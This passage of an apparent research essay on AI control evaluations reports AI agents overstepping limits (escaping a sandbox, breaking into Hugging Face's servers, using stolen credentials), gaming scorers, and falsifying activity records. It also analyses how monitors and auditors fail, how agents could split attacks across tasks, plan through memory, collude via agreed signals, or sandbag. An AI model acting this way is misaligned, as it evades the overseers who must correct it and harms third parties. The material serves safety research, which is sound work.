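The true figure for a coding agent could be better for several reasons. Sabotaged research may be harder to identify than a backdoor, because a research project can reach a wrong conclusion for many innocent reasons. The saboteur also knew the honest result before starting, which a real saboteur might not know. The auditors' experience varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think that people with more background in AI safety research might do significantly better. But the auditors also knew that any given record had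 a 50% chance of being sabotaged, an advantage real auditors would lack.

### When almost nothing is harmful

In Redwood's imaginary deployment, each of the 2,000 auditors would read about 500 tasks in six months. Even if the monitor sent all 100 harmful actions to the auditors, only one task in 10,000 would contain one, and about 95% of the auditors would never see one.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%. A similar change in auditors' miss rate would lower *s* from 0.93 to 0.70 and reduce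 safety in the running example from about 94% to 89%.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers show it too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, miss rates reach 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

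People miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how both correct detections and false alarms fall when targets are rare. Searchers also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each picture.

This may not carry over to auditing. Looking at an X-ray image takes seconds or minutes, whereas an auditor has two hours to follow an argument, rerun code and consult an AI assistant. But in both tasks, the material stays in view for as long as the reader wants. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes screening in this way from older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals that then disappeared. A code auditor who stops reading early because the last 400 changes were harmless would be making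 much the same mistake as a baggage screener. The size of the effect might be quite different, so 7% and 30% are best treated as a reason to test auditors under realistic conditions, not as estimates of the results.

### Review inside AI companies

Laboratory studies give auditors the complete record and time to read it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions reviewers work under at AI companies. The researchers used public documents to put together a description of a typical developer, then applied hazard analysis methods that engineers use for systems where accidents can happen without any single part failing.

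Even perfect auditors could discover a harmful action too late, because review often happens after the fact. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe checking their internal coding agents after a session has ended. OpenAI says its monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. By the time the monitor's risk score arrives, a colleague may already have approved the agent's change and merged it into the company's software.

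Human reviewers also see very little. Anthropic's process automatically filters the sessions and summarises what remains, and people review roughly thirty summaries a week. Over six months that would be about 780, compared with the million full audits in Redwood's example. A summary may also omit the detail that would have revealed an attack, so that even a skilled reader would miss it.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how an agent's own account of its work can anchor the person reviewing it. Agents usually submit code with an explanation of what it does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, instead of independently working out what the code does. The researchers stress that even careful reviewers will be anchored. Companies could hide the explanation until the reviewer has formed a judgment, but this would slow down review when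 the explanation is honest.

Other problems develop over months. The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers judge new work against a standard the agent largely wrote. The number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. These developments may each result from sensible decisions, but they all reduce the margin of safety, and a control evaluation run at the start of deployment would not reflect them.

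Carlucci and colleagues identify ways auditing can fail but do not show how often it does. They worked from published descriptions of how oversight is supposed to operate, did not confirm that the problems occur in practice, and deliberately did not rank them by likelihood or severity. Their method for analyzing gradual erosion assumes that everyone involved is doing their best. An agent working against its reviewers could make some of the problems worse, for instance by writing explanations meant to mislead.

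### False alarms and tired reviewers

An auditor can catch every attack by flagging everything, so a recognition rate means little without the false alarm rate. If Shenoy's auditors had flagged every record they rated at 30% or more, they would have recognised 82% of the sabotaged records but also flagged 73% of the honest ones.

At the stricter threshold of 54%, the auditors recognised 51% of sabotaged projects and raised false alarms on 31% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 research projects were sabotaged, auditors with the same error rates would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged projects and about 3,070 honest ones, so only 1.6% of their alarms would be correct. Somebody would have to investigate all 3,120 or so flagged projects, and would have the same difficulty as the auditors in telling sabotage from honest mistakes.

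The consequences are worse if an alarm is supposed to shut down the deployment. In Redwood's example, auditors who wrongly flagged one honest task in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms in six months. No company would accept that many shutdowns. The Redwood researchers suggest that before declaring a model clearly misaligned, auditors should need evidence so plain that a mistake is very unlikely. That seems necessary, but it lowers *s*, because some real attacks will look like ordinary errors and fall short of the standard. An evaluation should measure how often auditors recognize attacks under the standard of proof the company would actually apply.

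Frequent false alarms may also change how people work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises designing alerts so that engineers don't learn to ignore them. It also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation" in industrial control rooms, where operators lose the practice they need for the rare moments when they must step in. It adds that applying this idea to people who supervise software agents rests on analogy, not measurement. Evidence on how auditors' performance changes over months of reading harmless code would be more useful than another analogy with control rooms.

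### Planting test cases

Developers can measure how often auditors recognise harmful actions by slipping known examples into the audit queue, without telling the auditors which they are, and counting how many they catch. The evaluation can then use this rate, or preferably a lower bound on it, in place of the assumed 100%.

For common kinds of attack, the test takes little work. If auditors recognise all of 59 planted cases, the developer can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 95% of such cases. Showing a rate of 99% with the same confidence takes 299 cases without a miss, and showing 99.5%, the rate that Balesni's group assumed for their hypothetical reviewers, takes 598. At two hours each, 598 audits would use less than 0.1% of the auditing time in Redwood's deployment. The engineers in the smaller coding example, who read 50 changes a week, would spend twelve weeks on them.

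Planting test cases may also change how well auditors perform. If 2% of the million audits were tests, each auditor would see about ten harmful cases in six months, when most would otherwise have seen none. Auditors might become more alert because harmful cases would be less rare, and the measured rate would then be accurate only while the planting continued. If a developer tested its auditors for a month and then stopped, their performance could fall without the developer knowing.

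It is uncertain whether planted cases make people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did no better than having every image read twice. This matters less if a developer plants cases only to measure how well auditors recognize harmful actions, but a developer that hopes to improve their recognition might do as well to pay for a second auditor.

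The hardest problem is choosing which attacks to plant. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, and a scheming model would prefer the kinds that auditors miss. Shenoy and colleagues asked their saboteur, before it saw any results, to rate how easily auditors would catch each attack. No auditor, human or AI, even partly identified any act of sabotage in the records that the saboteur expected to be hardest. There were only three such records, two of them very similar, and auditors were no less suspicious of them overall. Still, an average over all the planted cases would have hidden this failure. Developers should report how often auditors recognize each kind of attack, and use the lowest rate if they can't rule out that the model would choose that kind.

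The red team may also be unable to produce attacks as subtle as the model's own, in which case even the lowest measured detection rate overstates how often auditors would catch the model. Auditors might learn to spot the planted cases by some feature that real attacks lack, or assume that anything suspicious is another test. The developer can reduce these risks by varying the cases, having outsiders write some of them, and requiring auditors to investigate every alarm in the same way. It also has to keep any planted backdoor that an auditor approves out of the released software.

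## What if an AI agent keeps memory from one task to the next?

Auditors usually read one task at a time, and the calculations so far also treat each task separately. This works if the agent is stateless, meaning that each instance carries nothing over from earlier tasks. What happened during the agent's 299th task then can't affect what it does on its 300th. Evaluators can measure the risk on a sample of single tasks, in any order, and add up the results for the whole deployment.

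Suppose a stateless agent has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm on each task. The chance that it causes serious harm at least once in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Even this calculation is invalid if the agent has a memory, because it multiplies probabilities across tasks as if the tasks were independent and assumes that the risk is the same on every task. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when either assumption fails.

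| | Average risk per task | Expected failures in 500 tasks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless agent, 0.1% on every task | 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Memory goes wrong in one deployment in ten, making the risk 1% per task there and zero elsewhere | 0.1% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Memory raises the risk steadily from 0.1% to 1% | 0.55% | 2.75 | 94% |

In the second row, failures are clustered, so most deployments have none and those with any have five on average. Links between tasks can't raise the chance of at least one failure very far above the simple estimate of 39%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 50% here. A change in the risk of each task can raise it much more. In the third row, evaluators who tested the agent with an empty memory would measure a risk of 0.1% per task and report a 39% chance of failure, when the true figure is 94%.

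### What an agent can remember

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, defines long-term memory as a way to store information and read it back later, across many tasks. The simplest form is a memory bank, a store of notes that the agent can search. The notes may be text or lists of numbers that people can't read. A shared codebase or a company's chat system can also act as memory, even if nobody designed it to, because an agent may leave a comment in a file and come across it a month later. Developers may also keep training the model during deployment, perhaps every few days, on recent code and conversations. This can work as memory too, but not if people's ratings decide which behaviour to reinforce, because the model then has no intended way to pass a particular fact to its later versions.

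A long session raises much the same problem within a single task. An agent that works alone for a week can make thousands of attempts, and a per-task evaluation would count them as one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also points out that people can't approve every action in advance if a run is long and unattended.

Mallen expects developers to give agents memory anyway, because an agent that has spent months building a codebase works better if it remembers why it built things as it did. Evaluation methods do not yet account for this memory. Chan observes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model.

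Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody is scheming. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), none of the models behaved unsafely without memory, but some did once they had stored experiences. The change could be abrupt, following a particular incident. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household and tested their safety every 20 steps. Their memories came only from harmless tasks, yet unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and no model returned to its original level. *MemEvoBench* (2026) removed a memory that had already gone bad, and the rate of unsafe responses dropped substantially.

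A likely mechanism is that agents save whatever earned good feedback and retrieve it for similar tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this memory misevolution. An agent can then repeat a shortcut that pleased one user in later tasks. Small losses also compound. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at each update. That loss is too small to detect by checking any single update, but after 50 updates the system has lost 40% of its compliance.

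These experiments measure drift in ordinary agents, but control evaluations are partly protected against drift because their red-team model is hostile from the start. Mallen similarly argues that a developer that could control a consistently scheming agent would also have dealt with one corrupted by its memory. This protection doesn't cover models that the evaluators trust. If the weaker monitor in the coding example kept notes from one review to the next, the evidence that it was trustworthy before deployment would gradually go out of date. Memory can also make a hostile agent a better attacker, which matters more for the estimate.

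### How much planning an agent can hide

The Redwood researchers who imagined a deployment of 200 million tasks argue that a red team can match a scheming model only if the model's private planning is limited. They would want to prevent the agents from efficiently devoting even 0.1% of their effort to planning how to defeat the safeguards, because evaluators have no easy way to find out what the agents would come up with.

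Their own figures show why 0.1% is a lot. The agents do the equivalent of 200,000 person-years of work in six months, so 0.1% of it is 200 person-years. A red team of ten people working for three months does 2.5 person-years. If every instance is stateless, the agents' 200 person-years are split into 200 million separate pieces, each equivalent to about seven seconds of human work, and no piece can build on another. A memory lets the agents combine these pieces.

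As long as private planning stays bounded, the researchers see three disadvantages for the model compared with the red team:

- It has less serial thinking time, meaning time for a chain of thoughts in which each builds on the one before.
- It has less information about the safeguards.
- It has had little practice at attacking, and no chance to try something against the safeguards, see it fail and improve it.

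Memory most directly removes the agent's shortage of thinking time, because the agent can save a half-finished plan and resume it on the next task. It reduces the shortage of information more slowly, as the agent records which of its changes were accepted without questions and which were not. This doesn't weaken evaluations that assume, as Shlegeris usually does, that the agent already knows the safeguards exactly. Memory only partly makes up for the lack of practice. The agent can learn from attacks that failed unnoticed, but any live attempt may get it caught, whereas a red team can fail thousands of times in private.

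Even a little practice can lower safety. The measured safety of 73% in the earlier example of 100 attacks (40 flagged, 15 successful, 45 quiet failures) assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures. Suppose the agent learns enough from one quiet failure to halve its chance of detection and double its chance of success on every later attempt. Safety is then 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30), or 58%.

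To limit this planning, the researchers would have agents write up their work in documents at regular intervals and keep only those documents as long-term memory. Monitors and auditors can read the documents, and rewording them can remove some hidden messages. Evaluators then measure how much unintended work an agent can do between documents and how much hidden information it can pass on in each one. Together, these measurements give an upper limit on how far a secret plan could advance. The researchers would tolerate some memory that people can't read, provided it stays within one project and doesn't last long.

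The researchers acknowledge that control evaluations could not give confidence that a deployment was safe if the only sufficiently useful agents needed unreadable, long-lasting memories that many instances could access, and nobody could rule out secret planning in some other way. They think acceptable designs will probably be available. They also worry that a red team with months to prepare may be too strong a stand-in for an agent whose planning is bounded, which would make the evaluation understate safety.

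### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to the model, then paused access after it behaved in ways during long runs that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, a model working on a public benchmark was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness and published the result. Earlier models had given up when they hit the restriction. A half-hour test would have recorded no escape by this model either.

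In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The model was open about what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so this wasn't scheming, which would have left less evidence.

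OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on these incidents and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also trained the model to remember its instructions, which its models had been doing less well on long runs. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the reviewers judged the missed ones to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

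This is a sensible check on whether the company had fixed the problems it knew about, but it gives no usable estimate of risk. OpenAI doesn't report the number of environments or the share of bad actions that the safeguards caught. It chose environments where it already knew what had gone wrong, so the result may not extend to new kinds of failure. OpenAI also cautions that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same misaligned action again, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A run in which the model behaved well doesn't test whether the safeguards would have caught the original action.

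There was no red team either. The model pursued its tasks too aggressively, but nobody had instructed or trained it to defeat the monitor. The severity ratings might also differ in a control evaluation, because evaluators would ask what a hostile model could have done with the same access. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. In another, the model went looking through other machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to other employees.

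OpenAI has kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the version now in use differs somewhat from the one it tested. By August it was further strengthening its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the urgency of this work partly to an incident in July, when the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

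### What a longer record gives the overseers

A per-task test can also make safety look worse than it is. Suppose an attack needs five separate code changes, and the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each one. In a test of a single change, the agent escapes notice 90% of the time. But across all five, if each flag is independent, the monitor has a 41% chance of flagging at least one, and an auditor who investigates that change can go back through the other four. An agent that plans across tasks must also store its plan, and overseers can search its memory if it is in plain text.

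But a longer record helps only if somebody looks for the right thing in it. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over several pull requests. A monitor that tracked suspicious build-up from one request to the next did substantially better than monitors that only saw more of the history. Using it as part of a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

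Xu also gives a formula for the most that any monitor can achieve by reading one record at a time:

> accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the monitor's success rates on harmful and harmless records, so guessing scores 50%. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of record differ, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never overlap. If an agent could split an attack across tasks so that each piece looked just like ordinary work, TV for a single task would fall to 0. Even a perfect monitor could then only guess from that task's record, because the evidence would lie in how the pieces fit together.

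Real monitors fall well short of this limit. Xu tested them on a different problem, in which an assistant sometimes gives one customer's data to another. Six language models that were given the correct value, but no instructions for comparing it, averaged 68% accuracy. When Xu added an explicit rule for the comparison, all six scored 100%. If this carries over to sabotage, developers who give their monitor a month of history should also tell it what to compare.

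*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assesses which safeguards would have addressed 95 failures in long agent runs. An independent judge that read evidence the agent had not used would have addressed 74% of them, and human review 33%. Restoring an earlier saved state would have addressed only one failure. In 20 cases the most direct remedy was a rule that the agent may not store a claim in memory without a source. These figures are judgements about what would have happened, and many of the failures were fabrications, not deliberate attacks. A scheming agent could follow the memory rule and still store true, well-sourced facts about its monitor.

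### Resets and compartments

Clymer concluded, in a Redwood Research blog post on takeaways from sketching a control safety case, that it is extremely important to restrict communication and divide AI work into compartments. Clymer argues that control is tractable largely because untrusted systems are "time-bound", and that tighter bounds make agents easier to control. Clymer's suggestions include regular resets, continued monitoring of the codebase, and organising the code so that few parts depend on one another.

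Resets also let evaluators test the whole block of tasks between resets, which is a better unit than a single task. If a developer wipes everything the agent can carry over after every 50 tasks, a deployment of 500 tasks becomes ten separate blocks. The red team can control the agent for a whole block, letting it take notes, learn from failures and spread an attack over several tasks. Evaluators then score each block and can again treat the results as independent.

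Evaluators who test in blocks of 50 tasks don't have to reproduce a long history. Mallen points out that even a synthetic memory bank as large as the real one would not reproduce the chain of events that determined which memories the agent kept. A history of 50 tasks is short enough to generate by running the tasks. Evaluators still need to do as much testing, however. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over the whole deployment is below 1%, they need about 149,000 test tasks without a failure, whether they run them as 299 complete deployments or as 2,981 blocks of 50.

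A memory wipe has to cover every place where the agent can store information. Deleting its notes achieves little if it can leave itself instructions in the codebase. Resets also make the agent less useful, because it has to relearn what it knew. Mallen suggests some less drastic measures, such as several separate memory banks, or a second copy of the model that monitors the agent without access to its memories. That copy might lack the context to see why an action is harmful. Giving it the memories would solve this, but would also let the agent leave messages for it.

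Some attacks will still take longer than any test. For these, the Redwood researchers propose testing each step separately, in an environment where the earlier steps have already succeeded. If an attack needs three steps and the red team completes each one half the time, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Evaluators can then estimate the risk of a months-long plan from a series of short tests, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the steps they choose. They have to think of the plan themselves, and each test has to include whatever knowledge the agent would have gathered by that point.

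## What if separate copies of a model can communicate or fail together?

Wiping an agent's memory achieves little if another copy of the model can tell it what it has forgotten. Companies that run many instances at once usually make three assumptions about them, and people often merge all three into "no collusion":

- The instances have no channel for exchanging information.
- They wouldn't cooperate against their overseers even if they had one.
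- They make mistakes independently, so one copy is likely to notice what another misses.

These assumptions can fail separately. Two instances may share a folder but use it only for their work, while others that would cooperate may have no way to communicate. Two honest reviewers on separate servers may both approve the same backdoor because neither recognises that kind of flaw, and cutting every channel between them wouldn't help.

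### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of attacks, and an attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 9% of attacks get through (0.3 × 0.3). If the reviewers are identical, they miss the same attacks, so 30% get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the miss rate of each reviewer and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Then

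> P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the rate at which independent reviewers would both miss an attack. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which equals the correlation times *m*(1 − *m*), the variance of a miss that happens with probability *m*. At a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5% of attacks.

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, independent | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
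|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 13.2% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |

The better the reviewers are, the more it distorts the result to wrongly assume that their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, this assumption understates joint misses by a factor of about two for the reviewers in the first row and about fifty for those in the last.

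In the earlier example of two monitors, the trusted monitor missed 40% of attacks and the copy of the agent missed 10%. Running both gave 99% safety, assuming they missed attacks independently. (For unequal miss rates, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].) At a correlation of 0.2, safety is 98.3%. At about 0.41, the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, the trusted monitor catches nothing that the copy misses, and safety falls to the copy's own 97.5%.

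Shared blind spots reduce safety when any one reviewer can stop an attack, but they can increase it when every safeguard must work. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attacks, and an auditor who read every attack would recognise 60%. The company stops an attack only if the monitor flags it and the auditor recognises it. If their errors are independent, the company stops 48% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it stops about 58%, because the monitor and auditor more often miss the same attacks. An evaluator who measured the two rates separately and multiplied them would understate safety in the correlated case.

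Evaluators can avoid the formula by running all the reviewers on the same attacks, as Olmo's group did with their five monitors, and counting how many get through. As with planted test cases, the count applies only to the mix of attacks in the test.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers may still share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the answers of others. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than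 themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A monitor checking an agent's code could likewise accept errors that it would have made itself.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how one sentence relates to another. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of items, close to the 30% in the example above. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 30% of attacks would both miss about 17%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and the roughly 94% that Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges.

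Some of these shared errors may not be errors, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But the errors were similarly correlated when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

Kohli expresses the result as an effective number of independent votes, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*], where *n* is the number of judges. The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above about 2.6.

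Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. (With that correlation and a miss rate of 8%, the formula for two reviewers gives about 7.4.) Leading models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three of Google's Gemini models were.

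Errors were much less correlated between strong and weak models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This is encouraging for companies that use a weaker trusted monitor alongside a stronger untrusted one, since each may catch attacks that the other misses. But the effective number of judges is a poor basis for choosing a panel. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. Hossain and colleagues also found that majority decisions can become less reliable even as the average correlation falls, if the errors are concentrated in a few judges.

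The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures can't be used in the formula for joint misses because they describe the size of numerical errors, not whether a reviewer missed something.

None of these experiments involved an adversary hiding an attack, so a control evaluator shouldn't simply reuse a correlation from them. But they do suggest that assuming models fail independently is a poor default, even for models from different companies.

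### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is unintentionally impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents.

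Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running, and found a way to contact them. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into the company's servers and copied private data.

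By then, the agents could work out the correct answer to every task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their activity and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were trying to get a passing score and, as far as the investigators could tell, were not engaged in long-term scheming. They discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. They often planned how to get past automated security checks, but very rarely how to avoid detection by people. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

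The incident is stronger evidence about isolation. Agents were exchanging messages in June. OpenAI erased those messages on July 6 and approved new experiments the next day. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the first runs starting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

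An evaluation that tested one agent at a time would have overstated safety. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Limits on private planning also depend on isolation, because agents that can communicate can combine small pieces of work, much as one agent can with a memory. Evaluators who rely on isolation should therefore let the red team control many instances at once and try to connect them. If the red team finds no channel, that is only modest evidence that none exists, because it can't search as widely as tens of thousands of agents running for days.

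### How the investigators worked

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the earlier incidents in training, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could not query the main model involved and had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. The roughly 285 records available during the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's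 models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, because many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The investigators checked samples but often had to trust the agents' results. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour look more innocent or its teamwork more impressive. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these AI-run searches.

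About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators were therefore using a model that took part in the attack to judge what the agents had done, which is the situation evaluators worry about when a model monitors itself. The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents in the incident were working under reduced safeguards. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim. Even if those safeguards would have detected the incident, the isolation had still failed.

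### Falsified records

A false record can mislead even a perfect auditor. In at least 96 of the records they examined, or about 7%, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that the agent had falsified part of the record. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the human investigators also received the falsified parts.

Every falsification the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. They couldn't rule out larger ones, which might have been harder to notice. Agents also tried to erase existing content from their records, but the investigators found no case where this worked by July 13. They learned about the falsified records only on their third visit, after an AI-run search for deception had missed them.

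A false record affects a control evaluation in the same way as an auditor who misses an attack. Let *f* be the share of harmful actions whose record hides the harm from the auditor. The risk per attempt becomes

> R = h(1 − qs(1 − f))

In the example where perfect auditing gave 95% safety (*h* = 0.25, *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 1), safety falls to 93.6% if *f* is 7% and to 75% if every harmful action has a false record. The 7% from the incident counts records with any falsified part, however trivial, so it isn't an estimate of *f*. An agent that wanted to hide an attack would falsify the record of that attack.

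Developers can compare an agent's record with evidence from another system. The investigators similarly checked that their data was complete by searching for the agents that had sent 100 random messages. In 93 cases, they found the exact action in an agent's record. A developer could make similar comparisons throughout a deployment, provided the agent can't alter both sources. The red team should also be allowed to tamper with records during a control evaluation. Otherwise the result depends on the records being accurate.

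### How well the agents coordinated

The agents divided up work, assigned one another tasks, and asked for approval before risky steps. Some accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods.

But their coordination was far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that somebody had changed its work after it had asked them to wait. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, the group began signing messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

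Some of the similarity in the agents' behaviour arose without coordination. Agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Copies of a model that face the same obstacle may well try the same solution, so similar behaviour alone doesn't show that they have communicated.

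Not every agent followed the same strategy. One decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the plan manipulative, and the other agent dropped the idea. These were rare exceptions. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

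The investigators' search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One defector can expose a conspiracy, but adding more copies of a model may not make an alert much more likely, because the copies are likely to make similar decisions. If each of 700 attackers instead had an independent 0.1% chance of alerting somebody, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did.

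Some agents saw no easy way to report what was happening, and others didn't consider it their task. Developers could give agents a way to report problems and test how often the agents use it, but they should be careful about counting each copy as an independent safeguard.

### Agreeing on a signal without a channel

Even without a communication channel, two copies of a model might collude by each guessing which signal the other would choose. The coding agent could then mark its backdoors with that signal so that a copy acting as its monitor lets them through, if people don't notice the signal.

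Evaluators could ask separate copies of a model to choose a signal and count how often they match, but a scheming model could deliberately choose badly, so the result may be too low. Training is the usual remedy for sandbagging, but here it might create the ability that the evaluators want to measure, making the result too high. If they reward copies for matching, the model may learn which signal to use, and every copy will then know it. Shlegeris, in the Redwood Research article on conservative assumptions, knows of no way to test this ability without training that might drastically improve it.

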